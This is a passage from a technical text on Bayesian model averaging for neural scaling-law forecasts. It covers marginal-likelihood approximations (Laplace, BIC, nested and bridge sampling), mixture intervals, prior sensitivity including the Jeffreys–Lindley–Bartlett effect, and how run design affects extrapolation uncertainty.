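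Posteriors can also concentrate at the edge of a parameter's allowed range. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) fitted 40 error-rate floors for models that answer questions about images. The median floor was 0.001, the lowest value the search allowed, for both perception and reasoning tasks.

**The Laplace approximation** replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centered on its peak. For d parameters, with best-fitting values θ̂ and curvature matrix H (the second derivatives of the negative log posterior at the peak), it gives

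log p(y | M) ≈ log p(y | θ̂) + log p(θ̂) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

The Laplace approximation needs one optimization and takes almost no time. It is exact for the polynomials in Connell and colleagues when the spread of the coefficients' prior is fixed, because the curves are linear in the coefficients and both the errors and the prior are normal. *Bayes factors for accelerated life testing models* (2021) repeats the standard caution that the approximation works well when the likelihood is symmetric and the number of parameters is moderate. The likelihood is not symmetric if it has a ridge that bends away from the peak. The asymmetry is more severe if the peak is at a floor of zero, because half of the approximating normal distribution would cover negative floors.

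The Laplace approximation also counts only one peak. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) demonstrates this with a model whose mean is the sine of its parameter. As the prior widens to cover more equally good peaks, the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant, but the Laplace estimate keeps falling. The broken power law has the same problem whenever its breaks can swap labels. With three breaks, every fit appears six times, so a Laplace estimate at one copy is too low by a factor of six. *Multimodal nested sampling* (2007) suggests using a separate normal approximation at each peak, which requires finding all the peaks.

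**The Bayesian information criterion**, or BIC, simplifies Laplace further by dropping the prior and every term that does not grow with the data:

BIC = −2 log p(y | θ̂) + d log n, with log p(y | M) ≈ −BIC/2

BIC divides a model's approximate marginal likelihood by √n for each extra parameter, whatever that parameter's prior, so it can be used without specifying priors. In effect, it assumes that each parameter's prior holds about as much information as one observation. Like Laplace's approximation, BIC works poorly for curved, bounded and multi-peaked posteriors. It also requires a count of independent observations.

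Zhao and colleagues used BIC to choose between an additive law and one with an added coupling term. The coupling term reduced the squared error from 1.221 to 1.182 but raised BIC by 115.2. With 650 data points, the better fit lowers BIC by about 21, while the added parameters, one for each of 20 groups plus a shared exponent, raise it by about 136. If the two laws have equal priors, the 115.2 difference gives model weights of 10^25 to 1 against the coupled law.

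Those odds are far too extreme to use, and BIC cannot supply weights for an average here, although it was a reasonable screening tool. The 650 points come from 26 models, each measured under 25 combinations of benchmark and image size, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The residuals also show a trend, averaging −0.037 where the error rate is lowest and +0.014 where it is highest. When a group's coupling coefficient is zero, the exponent has no effect on that group's curve, so the likelihood is flat in a direction where BIC assumes a peak.

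**Nested sampling** turns the integral over all parameters into an integral over one variable. Let Λ(a) be the likelihood threshold above which a fraction a of the prior probability lies. As Martino and Llorente (2026) explain in *Nested Sampling*, the marginal likelihood is the area under Λ(a) as a goes from 0 to 1. The algorithm draws N live points from the prior, then repeatedly replaces the point with the lowest likelihood with a new draw from the part of the prior where the likelihood is higher. Each step multiplies the remaining prior probability by about e^(−1/N). The estimate is the sum of each removed point's likelihood times the prior probability lost at that step.

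The points start spread across the whole prior, so the method can find several peaks and follow a curved ridge. Drawing the replacement points is the hard part, and Martino and Llorente argue that it can be harder than sampling from the posterior. They also report that the method can perform poorly with very vague priors and cannot work with improper ones, which have infinite total weight.

Nested sampling can also lose a peak by chance. Buchner (2026), in *Mode Collapse in Nested Sampling*, models the number of live points on each of two peaks as a random walk. Replacements usually start from a randomly chosen surviving point, so a peak that loses all its points never returns. Buchner recommends that the number of live points exceed H/p by a comfortable margin, where H is the information gained from the data in nats and p is the smaller peak's share of the remaining prior probability. With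 H at 20 and p at 5%, that means more than 400 points, and preferably a few times as many. A peak can also be missed at the start. If it covers 1% of the prior, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 initial points land on it.

**Bridge sampling** starts from posterior samples, which a forecaster usually already has. It compares them with samples from a proposal, a simple distribution g whose total probability is known:

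p(y | M) = average of h × likelihood × prior over proposal samples / average of h × g over posterior samples

The bridge function h sets how much weight each parameter value gets. The best h depends on the marginal likelihood, which is unknown, so the method starts with a guess and updates it until the estimate converges. *bridgesampling* (Gronau, Singmann and Wagenmakers, 2017) describes software that does this automatically. By default, the software transforms the parameters to remove their limits, then uses a normal distribution with the posterior's mean and covariance as the proposal. It fits the proposal to half of the posterior samples and computes the estimate from the other half, because using the same samples for both can make the estimate too low.

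The estimate's accuracy depends on how much the proposal and the posterior overlap. A normal proposal overlaps poorly with a strongly curved ridge, so the estimate varies from one attempt to the next. A warped version reshapes the posterior to increase the overlap. Neither version can recover a peak that the original sampler never visited, and repeated estimates from the same samples would agree even though they all missed that peak.

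Scaling laws with few parameters also allow a shortcut. The additive law, for example, is linear in E, A and B once its exponents are fixed. If the forecaster assumes normal errors in the loss itself and normal priors on those three parameters, the integral over them has an exact formula, apart from a correction for keeping them positive. The forecaster can then integrate over the two exponents numerically on a fine grid. For longer formulas, nested sampling is the safest main method when the forecaster suspects several peaks, with bridge sampling as a check. An error of 0.5 in a log marginal likelihood changes the odds between two forms by a factor of 1.6.

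All of these comparisons require the same data, on the same scale, with every constant kept. Sampling software often drops constants that do not affect the posterior within one form, but these constants do affect the weights. Scores of predictive accuracy cannot replace these comparisons. Wadell and colleagues use the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion to compare their laws, which estimates how well a fitted form would predict new data like those already seen. This criterion averages over the posterior instead of the prior, so weights based on it would define a different kind of average.

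### Combining the forecasts

With the weights in hand, the combined forecast for the target loss L* is a mixture:

p(L* | y) = Σ w_k p_k(L* | y)

Each p_k is the predictive distribution under one form, including uncertainty about its parameters and the noise of a single run. If μ_k and s_k are its mean and standard deviation, the mixture has

mean μ = Σ w_k μ_k

variance = Σ w_k s_k² + Σ w_k (μ_k − μ)²

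The first sum in the variance is the average uncertainty within the forms, and the second is the disagreement between them, which can be larger. In the chemistry model fitted by Wadell and colleagues, the 95% interval for the floor is 0.0001 to 0.008 when the law corrects for badly chosen training settings and 0.010 to 0.044 when it doesn't. The intervals don't overlap, so neither alone adequately reflects how uncertain the floor is.

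The mean and variance are not enough to set an interval, because a mixture of normal distributions is generally not normal. Connell and colleagues point out that a mixture tends to have wider tails than a single normal distribution and can have several peaks. With equal weights and a noise of 0.03, the two forecasts from the previous section, 2.50 and 2.69, form a mixture with a 90% interval of 2.46 to 2.73. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a 90% interval of 2.43 to 2.76.

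The correct endpoint for probability q is the loss at which the weighted cumulative probabilities add up to q:

Σ w_k F_k(L*) = q

F_k(L*) is the probability, under form k, of a loss no greater than L*. In practice, the forecaster can simulate the mixture. For each draw, the forecaster picks a form with probability equal to its weight, samples parameters from that form's posterior, computes the loss at the target and adds run noise. After 100,000 draws, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated losses are the ends of the 95% interval.

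An equal-tailed interval includes the gap between two separated peaks. Connell and colleagues instead use the region of highest probability, which can consist of separate pieces. An equal-tailed interval suits a developer who wants a single range, but the forecaster should also report any separate peaks.

### How fast the weights concentrate

The likelihood multiplies across runs, so small differences in fit quickly become large differences in weight. A curve that misses by one noise standard deviation loses ½ × 1² from its log likelihood on each run, on average. Over 50 independent runs it loses 25, which lowers its likelihood by a factor of e^25, or about 7 × 10^10. Chance moves the total by about 7 in either direction, far too little to change which curve gets more weight.

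The table shows the factor by which the data favor a curve with no misfit, for different sizes of misfit and numbers of runs.

| Misfit per run, in noise standard deviations | 10 runs | 50 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 520 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 520 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 1 | 150 | 7 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^43 |

Estimating the noise from the residuals weakens this effect, because a poor fit then raises the noise estimate. With 50 runs, a misfit of one standard deviation roughly doubles the sum of squared residuals, which favors the better form by a factor of about 2^25, or 3 × 10^7. The worse form still gets practically no weight.

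A form can drop out of the interval long before its weight gets that small. Suppose one of two forms predicts a lower loss than the other, and their forecasts don't overlap. Once the lower form's weight falls below 2.5%, its whole forecast lies outside the 95% interval. With equal priors, this happens when its log marginal likelihood is about 3.7 below the other form's. Over 50 runs, a misfit of 0.38 noise standard deviations per run is enough to produce that difference. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.005 nats, that misfit is about 0.002 nats.

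Imperfect tuning can easily shift losses by that much. A learning rate that suits mid-sized models slightly better than small ones bends the measured curve, and the weights then favor whichever form bends the same way. This is a serious weakness for long extrapolations, because a detail irrelevant to the target may determine the weights and remove the disagreement between plausible forms that averaging is supposed to preserve.

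If the set contains the true form, concentration is desirable because the weight on that form approaches 1 with enough data. If the set is misspecified, meaning it lacks the true form, the weight can concentrate on a form that predicts much worse at the target than the best form in the set. A later section examines how this affects coverage.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a forecaster measures losses of 3.5 nats at 10^18 FLOPs and 2.8 nats at 10^20 FLOPs in small runs, and wants to predict the loss at 10^26 FLOPs, an extrapolation ratio of one million. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the curve passes exactly through both values and ignore the noise in the target run. The floor E is then the only unknown.

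Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss by (2.8 − E)/(3.5 − E). The target is three such increases beyond 10^20, so the forecast is

E + (2.8 − E)⁴ / (3.5 − E)³

This gives 1.43 nats at the target for a floor of 0, 1.64 for a floor of 0.9 and 1.95 for a floor of 1.7. The curves with floors of 0 and 0.9 differ by 0.21 nats at the target, but by only 0.008 nats at 10^19 FLOPs, halfway between the two measurements on a logarithmic scale.

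The set has two forms with equal prior probability. One is a pure power law, with E fixed at 0. The other has a floor E, with a uniform prior from 0 to 2. Suppose that further runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs give E a roughly normal posterior under the second form, with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.4, truncated at 0 and 2.

The pure power law is a special case of the form with a floor, so the forecaster can compare them without computing either integral. Bayes' rule says that the posterior density at E = 0 equals the prior density there, times the probability of the data when E = 0, divided by the marginal likelihood of the form with a floor. If the two forms share the same prior on their other parameters, the probability of the data when E = 0 is the marginal likelihood of the pure power law. Rearranging gives the Savage–Dickey ratio:

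p(y | power law) / p(y | floor form) = posterior density at E = 0 / prior density at E = 0

The prior density is 0.5 between 0 and 2. Zero lies 2.25 standard deviations below the posterior mean, where the normal density is 0.079. Cutting off the tails below 0 and above 2 removes 1.5% of the probability, and rescaling raises the density at zero to 0.081. The ratio of posterior to prior density at zero is therefore 0.081/0.5, or about 0.16, which gives weights of 0.14 for the pure power law and 0.86 for the form with a floor.

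With its best-fitting value of E, the form with a floor makes the data 12.6 times as probable as the pure power law does. Averaging over the prior on E penalizes the form's flexibility and cuts that ratio to 6.2. If the fit had used 100 runs, BIC would have divided the 12.6 by 10 for the extra parameter and given the pure power law a weight of 0.44.

In the combined forecast, 14% of the probability is at 1.43, the pure power law's prediction. The other 86% is spread above that value, because the forecast rises steadily with the floor E. The 2.5% point is therefore 1.43. The median is a loss of 1.62, which corresponds to a floor of 0.82, and the 97.5% point is a loss of 1.92, which corresponds to a floor of 1.64. The 95% interval is therefore about 1.43 to 1.92. Including run noise of 0.01 nats would lower the bottom end to 1.42.

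| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Quantiles of the mixture | 1.43 to 1.92 |
| Normal distribution with the mixture's mean (1.63) and standard deviation (0.13) | 1.36 to 1.89 |
| Weighted average of the two forms' endpoints | 1.46 to 1.86 |
| Form with a floor, used alone | 1.47 to 1.93 |

The normal interval includes losses below 1.43, which are impossible under either form, and its upper end is too low. Averaging the endpoints is worse, because the resulting interval entirely excludes the pure power law's predictions and contains only 79% of the mixture's probability. The form with a floor gives nearly the same interval as the mixture. It already allows floors close to zero, so adding the pure power law mostly shifts probability toward the bottom of the range.

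These figures assume a normal posterior, and the ratio depends on its tail, where a normal approximation is least reliable. Suppose all the information about the floor came from runs at 10^19 FLOPs, with an average loss of 3.1226 and a standard error of 0.0049. A Laplace approximation would give the same mean and standard deviation as above. But the loss at 10^19 changes more slowly with E when E is small, so the true posterior has a longer tail toward zero. Integrating it numerically raises the Savage–Dickey ratio from 0.16 to 0.57 and the weight of the pure power law from 0.14 to 0.36. The median falls to 1.53 and the interval becomes 1.43 to 1.80.

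## How the priors change the weights and the interval

In the worked example, the pure power law's weight of 0.14 depends on the flat prior from 0 to 2 nats that the forecaster chose for the floor before looking at any losses. A flat prior from 0 to 20 nats would have given almost the same fitted curve but a weight of 0.62.

### Why a wider prior lowers a form's weight

The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the prior. In the worked example, floors between about 0 and 2 fit the losses reasonably well, and floors much above 2 fit extremely badly. Raising the prior's upper limit from 2 to 20 adds almost only floors that fit badly, so the average falls to about a tenth of its previous value. The posterior barely changes, because normalizing it cancels a constant prior density. A forecaster who checks the prior by looking at the fitted curve or its error band will therefore see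 no difference.

The table repeats the worked example with four upper limits on the floor and everything else unchanged.

| Upper limit on the floor | Weight of the pure power law | Median forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.62 | 1.43 to 1.92 |
| 2.8 | 0.18 | 1.61 | 1.43 to 1.93 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 1.43 | 1.43 to 1.86 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 1.43 | 1.43 to 1.67 |

Raising the limit from 2 to 20 lowers the median by 0.19 nats but the top of the interval by only 0.06, because the form with a floor still has 38% of the probability, well above the 2.5% needed to affect the top of the interval. Once the limit passes about 490, that form's weight drops below 2.5% and the interval shrinks to 1.43 plus or minus run noise. A forecaster who chooses a very wide prior out of caution therefore gets a very narrow interval.

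Physical limits on the loss floor prevent the worst of this problem. One of the small runs already reached a loss of 2.8 nats, so the floor cannot be higher than that, and a flat prior up to 20 puts 86% of its probability on impossible values. Upper limits of 2 and 2.8 nats are both defensible, and they give nearly the same forecast.

### Jeffreys, Lindley and Bartlett

Harold Jeffreys described the underlying mathematics in his 1939 book *Theory of Probability*, but it became famous through Dennis Lindley's 1957 paper "A Statistical Paradox". Lindley himself pointed out that Jeffreys had described it first, according to *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013). The same year as Lindley's paper, M. S. Bartlett published a comment on it that *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls a crucial correction.

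All three compared a hypothesis that fixes a parameter at one value with a hypothesis that leaves it free. Suppose the estimate lies z standard errors from the fixed value, the standard error is s, and the free parameter has a normal prior centered on the fixed value with standard deviation τ. The data then favor the fixed value by the factor

B = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp[−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²)]

When the prior width τ is much larger than the standard error s, B is close to (τ/s) × exp(−z²/2). Lindley kept z fixed and let the sample grow, which shrinks s and makes B grow without limit, while the p-value from an ordinary significance test stays the same. Bartlett pointed out that widening the prior can also make B arbitrarily large, even with the data unchanged.

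In the worked example, the estimated floor of 0.9 is 2.25 standard errors from zero, so a two-sided significance test rejects a floor of zero (p = 0.02). But under the prior that extends up to 20, a floor of zero still gets most of the weight.

Lindley's effect does little harm to a forecast. Suppose a hundred times as many runs cut the standard error to 0.04 and put the estimated floor at 0.09, again 2.25 standard errors from zero. With a prior from 0 to 2, the pure power law would get a weight of 0.62. Favoring the wrong form would change the forecast little, because floors of 0 and 0.09 give predicted losses of 1.43 and 1.45 at the target. Bartlett's effect can do more harm, because it can give the same weight to a form whose forecast is 0.21 nats below that of the best-fitting floor.

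The effect multiplies across parameters. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact formula for linear regression under Zellner's g-prior, where one constant, g, sets the width of the prior on every coefficient. With κ = g/(g + 1), the posterior mean is κ times the least-squares estimate, and the marginal likelihood of a form with p coefficients contains the factor (1 − κ)^(p/2). Raising g from 100 to 10,000 changes the estimates by 1% but makes that factor about ten times smaller for each coefficient. By this arithmetic, the marginal likelihood of a law with three more well-measured parameters than its rival, such as Farseer against Skaling, would fall about a thousandfold relative to the rival's.

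A flat prior over an infinite range is improper. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) explains that improper priors leave arbitrary constants in the comparison, so the weights can take any value. *Rejoinder* (2009), part of a published discussion of Jeffreys's book, credits Bartlett with helping to exclude improper priors from model comparison. They are acceptable for a parameter that has the same meaning in every form, because the constant then cancels.

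*Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) argues that Bartlett's result is a paradox only if you believe that a very wide prior represents ignorance, and calls that belief a fallacy. The scaling example supports this view, because a flat prior up to 20 nats makes a strong and false assumption about language models by giving the floor only a 14% chance of being below 2.8 nats.

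### Parameters without natural limits

The amplitude A has no useful upper limit when compute is measured in raw FLOPs. If the excess loss is 1 nat at 10^20 FLOPs, A is 100 when the exponent is 0.1 and a million when it is 0.3. If compute is rescaled so that A is the excess loss of a reference run, A can't exceed that run's total loss, and the limits on A are as firm as those on the loss floor.

Choosing a prior for the location of a break in slope is harder, because rescaling does not limit where a break could occur. Suppose the small runs span a factor of 100 in compute and locate a break precisely. A prior spread evenly over the logarithm of compute could cover only those two orders of magnitude, or it could cover twenty. The wider prior lowers the marginal likelihood of the broken power law by a factor of ten, even though the fitted break is the same.

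The sharpness of a break behaves differently because, beyond some point, making the break sharper no longer noticeably changes the fit to the measured losses. The likelihood therefore levels off instead of falling to zero, and extending the prior toward ever sharper breaks moves the form's marginal likelihood only as far as that of a perfectly sharp break.

### Parameters that return their prior

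When the small runs contain no information about a parameter, its posterior equals its prior. Widening that prior changes the form's forecast but not its weight.

Before any further runs, the worked example has only two measured losses, and a curve with any floor below 2.8 can pass through both. With a flat prior on the floor from 0 to 2, the form with a floor gives a 95% interval of 1.44 to 2.09 at the target. With a flat prior from 0 to 2.8, it gives 1.45 to 2.73. Both upper limits on the floor are physically possible, and raising the limit from 2 to 2.8 nearly doubles the width of the interval.

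A break beyond the small runs has the same effect, and a vaguer prior can again give a narrower interval. Suppose the earlier curve has a floor of 2 and an exponent of 0.10, the small runs go up to 10^21 FLOPs, and the target is 10^23. The forecaster is certain that the exponent will halve somewhere beyond the small runs and thinks the break is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten in compute. If the prior on the break stops at the target, the 90% interval for the curve is 2.51 to 2.62. If the prior extends to 10^41, the break has only a 10% chance of coming before the target, and the interval is 2.50 to 2.56. If it extends past 10^61, the interval shrinks to a single value, 2.50. Extra runs below 10^21, however many, could not show which of these priors is right.

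*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a real fit with parameters like these, using the additive law for models trained on particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The fitted data exponent is only about 0.06, so ten times the data reduces the data term by only about 13%. The fit shows only that the floor is below about 0.2. Theory requires a floor above zero, but the paper extrapolates with the near-zero fitted value and warns against reading it as the true floor. A Bayesian fit would include the uncertainty that this single value leaves out, but its posterior between 0 and 0.2 would largely follow the prior.

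Zhao and Ren note that estimating the floor adds uncertainty tied to the amplitude and the slope. A prior on any one of these three parameters therefore also affects the other two and the forecast.

### Priors in published fits

Wadell and colleagues publish every prior for their chemistry scaling law. The exponents have flat priors from 0 to 2, following Hoffmann and colleagues. The amplitudes have log-normal priors with a median of 500 and a standard deviation of 2 in the natural logarithm, a spread meant to be only weakly informative. The floor has a log-normal prior with the same spread and a median of 0.01, which Wadell and colleagues call slightly optimistic and base on experience with stabilizing training.

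Comparing these priors with the fitted intervals shows which ones mattered. The floor's prior has a 95% range of 0.0002 to 0.5, and its posterior interval is 0.0001 to 0.008. The data clearly ruled out high floors, but the lower end of the posterior interval appears to come from the prior, because cutting the prior off at 0.008 would also put the lower end at about 0.0001.

The amplitude on model size has the opposite problem. Its prior has a 95% range of about 10 to 25,000, while its posterior runs from 4,600 to 390,000. The data moved the amplitude well above the values the prior favored, but the prior still lowered the estimate, because its density on a log scale is about 140 times as high at the bottom of the posterior interval as at the top. A larger amplitude goes with a steeper exponent, so this prior probably lowered the exponent too. Wadell and colleagues tried one alternative prior,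 on the noise variance, and got comparable results. That suggests the results are not sensitive to the noise prior, but testing the priors on the floor and the amplitudes would have been more useful for extrapolation.

Lee and colleagues list separate priors for each form they fitted by sampling. For the power law with a floor, the floor has a flat prior from 0 to 1 on rescaled losses, which is close to a physical limit. For the flat-start form, the logarithm of the amplitude has a flat prior from 1 to 1,000. They used these ranges to produce a forecast from each form separately. The ranges are unsuitable for computing weights, because lowering the upper limit from 1,000 to 100 would multiply the flat-start form's marginal likelihood by about ten if the fit lies below 100.

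One of their priors also constrains the forecast. For the shifted form, the logarithm of d has a flat prior from 0 to 1, with the largest x scaled to 1. Every curve this prior allows has flattened by the largest x to at most half its initial slope on logarithmic axes. The prior therefore excludes the pure power law, where d is zero.

Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated curves, adjusting the priors by hand until the curves looked like real ones from several fields. A 60-step automatic search then found slightly better settings. If the curves that guided these choices included the test curves, the network's scores somewhat overstate its performance. Their comparisons of different priors show that a more flexible prior can make predictions worse. Allowing breaks raised the average log likelihood of unseen points from 2.90 to 3.24 on image tasks but lowered it from 2.92 to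 2.82 on language tasks. Adding segments where the loss rises lowered the language score further, to 2.77.

Chen and colleagues derive their closed-form interval for the floorless law by assuming no prior knowledge of the parameters, and note that the Bayesian and conventional intervals are then the same. This works for a forecast from one form, but the improper prior it relies on cannot be used to compute a model weight. For curves with a floor, they use log-normal priors that cover plausible ranges, but the paper gives no numbers for these priors, so another forecaster could not reproduce a marginal likelihood.

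### Remedies and their drawbacks

**Physical limits** are the easiest remedy to apply. The floor must lie between zero and the lowest loss any model has reached on the same text, and the exponent must be positive. But these limits do not determine the shape of the prior between them. In the worked example, a flat prior from 0 to 2.8 gives the pure power law a weight of 0.18. A prior flat in the logarithm of the floor gives it 0.22 if the prior starts at 0.01 and 0.29 if it starts at 0.0001. These differences are tolerable, but physical limits do not constrain a break beyond the small runs.

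Priors built from earlier scaling curves can fill that gap if those curves extend far enough. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) uses such a prior to forecast how a single training run will continue. The prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. Its mean is the average of the earlier curves, and its covariance comes from their variation around that average. The paper uses 13 earlier runs in one case and 9 in another. The method also flags a forecast as unreliable when its predicted spread is too large relative to its mean.

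A covariance estimated from 13 curves allows at most 12 independent ways of departing from their average, so apart from noise, this prior gives no probability to a new curve that bends in a way none of the 13 did. Past data also can't show what happens at the frontier. Earlier training runs show what usually happens at the end of training, because they reached it, but no earlier family of models has reached the scale of a record-breaking run.

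A learned prior can also change the weights in unexpected ways. Suppose earlier models trained on similar text had floors averaging 1.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Using this as the prior in the worked example raises the pure power law's weight from 0.14 to 0.31, because lower floors fit the new runs better. The median forecast rises by 0.2 nats to 1.83, and the 95% interval becomes 1.43 to 2.04. This forecast is better if the earlier text really was similar, but otherwise the shift is unjustified.

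Theory could in principle supply a prior on the exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that networks fall into classes with fixed exponents, and that changes to architecture or data alter only the coefficients. It gives a model-size exponent of one-third when width and depth are well balanced, which would justify a narrow prior for networks known to belong to that class. But the fitted exponent is about 0.23 for the particle models and 0.77 to 1.09 for the chemistry models, so a narrow prior at one-third would be risky for a new kind of data.

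Hierarchical priors estimate the typical parameter values and their spread across families at the same time as the new curve, so the fit itself determines how much to borrow from earlier work. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the training curves of 30 small language models, arranged by embedding size and number of layers. The method models each curve as an unknown shared average plus its own deviation. It trains on some of the curves and predicts the rest, and repeated simulation turns these predictions into a distribution over scaling laws.

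The main objection to a hierarchy is the small number of families. With five earlier families, the 95% range for the spread between them runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, the same as for run noise with five repeats, so the prior on that spread also matters. A hierarchy also assumes that the new recipe is a typical member of the population, which is doubtful for a frontier model with a new architecture or data mix. The curves in Schram and colleagues come from one architecture and one dataset, so they vary much less than curves from different architectures and data mixes would.

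**BIC's implicit prior**, a unit-information prior, requires no choice from the forecaster, but it may be absurd. In the worked example with 100 runs, the standard error of 0.4 corresponds to a prior centered on the estimate with a standard deviation of 4 nats. Only 27% of that prior lies between 0 and 2.8. BIC therefore gave the pure power law a weight of 0.44, whereas a sensible flat prior gives 0.14 to 0.18.

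**Fractional and intrinsic Bayes factors** use part of the data to make a vague prior usable. The fractional version raises the likelihood to a small power, averages the result over the prior, and divides the ordinary marginal likelihood by this average. The prior's constant density appears in both, so it cancels. In the worked example, the pure power law gets a weight of 0.18 when the likelihood is raised to the power 0.01 and 0.19 when it is raised to 0.1, whether the prior on the floor stops at 2.8 or at 20. The intrinsic version uses a few runs to turn the vague prior into a proper one, computes the marginal likelihood from the rest, and averages over different choices of those few runs.

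Either method would have prevented the jump to 0.62. But the fraction is arbitrary, and scaling studies often have few runs to spare. A curve with three parameters and unknown noise needs at least four runs for each training set, and four runs of similar size hardly constrain the floor. Neither method helps with a break at a scale beyond the largest run, since the data contain no information about it. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* describes another correction, Robert's 1993 proposal to change the prior odds between forms as their parameter priors widen. Multiplying the prior odds of the form with a floor by ten would exactly offset a tenfold wider range, but those odds would no longer express how plausible the form is.

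Reporting the interval under several priors shows how much it depends on the prior. In the worked example, the intervals from the flat priors with limits of 2 and 2.8 and from the prior based on earlier models together span 1.43 to 2.04. This combined range contains all three intervals, so its coverage is at least as high as any of theirs, but it has no stated probability of its own. Its width also depends on which priors the forecaster considers reasonable, and including every possible prior on a late break makes it too wide to plan with.

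Stacking, an alternative that weights forms by how well they predict held-out runs, largely avoids Bartlett's effect, but each form's forecast still depends on its prior. For a long extrapolation, it is most useful to combine physical limits on the floor, amplitudes and exponents with at least two explicit priors on late breaks. The forecaster should publish the interval under each of these priors before the large run starts, because once the result is known it is too easy to find a prior whose interval would have covered it.

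## How the choice of training runs changes the forecast

A forecaster chooses the smallest and largest run sizes and how many runs to train at each size, all of which the earlier sections treated as fixed. These choices can change the credible interval as much as the priors do.

### How forecast variance grows with distance

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the floor. The logarithm of the excess loss is then a straight line in u, the logarithm of compute, and least squares gives a forecast at the target u* that is a weighted sum of the n measured values. The weight on run j is

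h_j = 1/n + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S, where ū is the average of the u_j and S = Σ (u_j − ū)²

If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the variance of the forecast is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

variance = σ² × [1/n + (u* − ū)²/S]

The first term comes from uncertainty about the height of the line and the second from uncertainty about its slope. Far from the data, the second term dominates, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the center of the runs. If the runs evenly cover a factor of 100 in compute, the standard deviation is twice its central value at the largest run and 6.1 times its central value at 300 times the compute of the largest run.

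An unknown floor makes this much worse. The example here uses the made-up curve from the first section, with a floor of 2 nats, an exponent of 0.10 and a target at 10^23 FLOPs, and assumes the forecaster has only three runs. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast as a multiple of the noise in each measured loss.

| Compute of the three runs (FLOPs) | Floor known | Floor estimated |
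|---|---|---|
| 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| 10^17, 10^19, 10^21 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The floor is estimated from how much the curve bends between the runs, and over a short range the curve hardly bends. In the first row, the standard deviation of the floor itself is 47 times the noise. Spreading the runs over a factor of 10,000, as in the second row, cuts that to 12 times. Very small runs, which take little compute, are therefore valuable, provided they follow the same curve as the large ones.

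Lourie and colleagues use the straight-line weights to conclude that errors at the ends of the range affect the forecast most, while those near the center have little effect. This no longer holds when the floor is a free parameter. In the first row of the table, measuring the loss 0.01 nats too high in the middle run, at 10^20 FLOPs, lowers the forecast by 0.051. The same error raises it by 0.045 at 10^21 FLOPs and by 0.016 at 10^19.

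### Why independent samples give different floors

These multiples help explain why Lourie and colleagues, as mentioned in the first section, got widely varying floors when they fitted the same law to independent samples of 128 small runs. They fixed the random seeds and drew training settings, such as learning rate and batch size, at random, so the runs differed mainly in those settings. They then fitted the law to the best loss found at each combination of model size and token count. Much of the variation between floors therefore probably came from luck in the search for good settings.

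That kind of error is one-sided because, leaving seed noise aside, the best of M random tries can't be better than the true optimum. Lourie and colleagues show that the expected gap shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of settings that matter. Matching the expected gap from 100 tries at γ = 2 takes about 14 tries at γ = 1 and 858 at γ = 3.

They also found that γ tends to fall as models grow. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If every size gets the same tuning effort, the smallest models will tend to have the most excess loss from poor tuning. When the loss floor is estimated as part of the fit, this excess makes the curve appear to drop quickly and then level off, which raises the forecast loss. When the floor is fixed in advance, the same error steepens the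 slope and lowers the forecast loss.

Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried 4 hyperparameter settings per model size, but when they tried 256, they got an accurate one from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. Small runs that seem to follow a different law may therefore just need better tuning.

### Equally good fits that disagree

Fitting software usually returns a single curve, even when many others fit the data equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) first fit the additive law with the standard procedure, which runs a local optimizer from 3,125 starting points (five values for each of five parameters) and keeps the best result. They then searched for parameters that fit the runs at least as well as that result but predict the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute.

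They did this for four real sets of runs: 149 on the DCLM dataset, the 81 small runs of Marin's Delphi suite, 123 from the Chinchilla study and 133 from Meta's Llama 3. The values for the last two came from published charts. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the highest and lowest curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

Those factors matter less for forecasting loss than their size suggests, because the curves are nearly flat at that scale. On the made-up curve at 10^23 FLOPs, 14 times the compute lowers the loss by 0.12 nats and 146 times lowers it by 0.20. Both reductions are still far larger than the noise between runs.

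Part of the disagreement comes from poor optimization. To measure it, Mlodozeniec and Frei built a search that divides the parameter space into boxes, calculates a lower bound on the fitting error in each box, and discards boxes that cannot beat the best fit so far. This guarantees a fit within a chosen tolerance of the best one. The standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum. A better optimizer would have excluded some of the extreme curves.

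Better optimization does not remove the problem. In a synthetic test with ten runs and 2% noise, the fits within 1% of the minimum error predicted losses from 0.12 to 0.24 at 300 times the largest run. Mlodozeniec and Frei made this case ambiguous on purpose by generating the data from a power law with a bend. For the real sets, the guaranteed version of this calculation took too much computation at such tight tolerances, so they used a local search. That search can miss extreme curves, so the true ranges are at least as wide as the ones they found.

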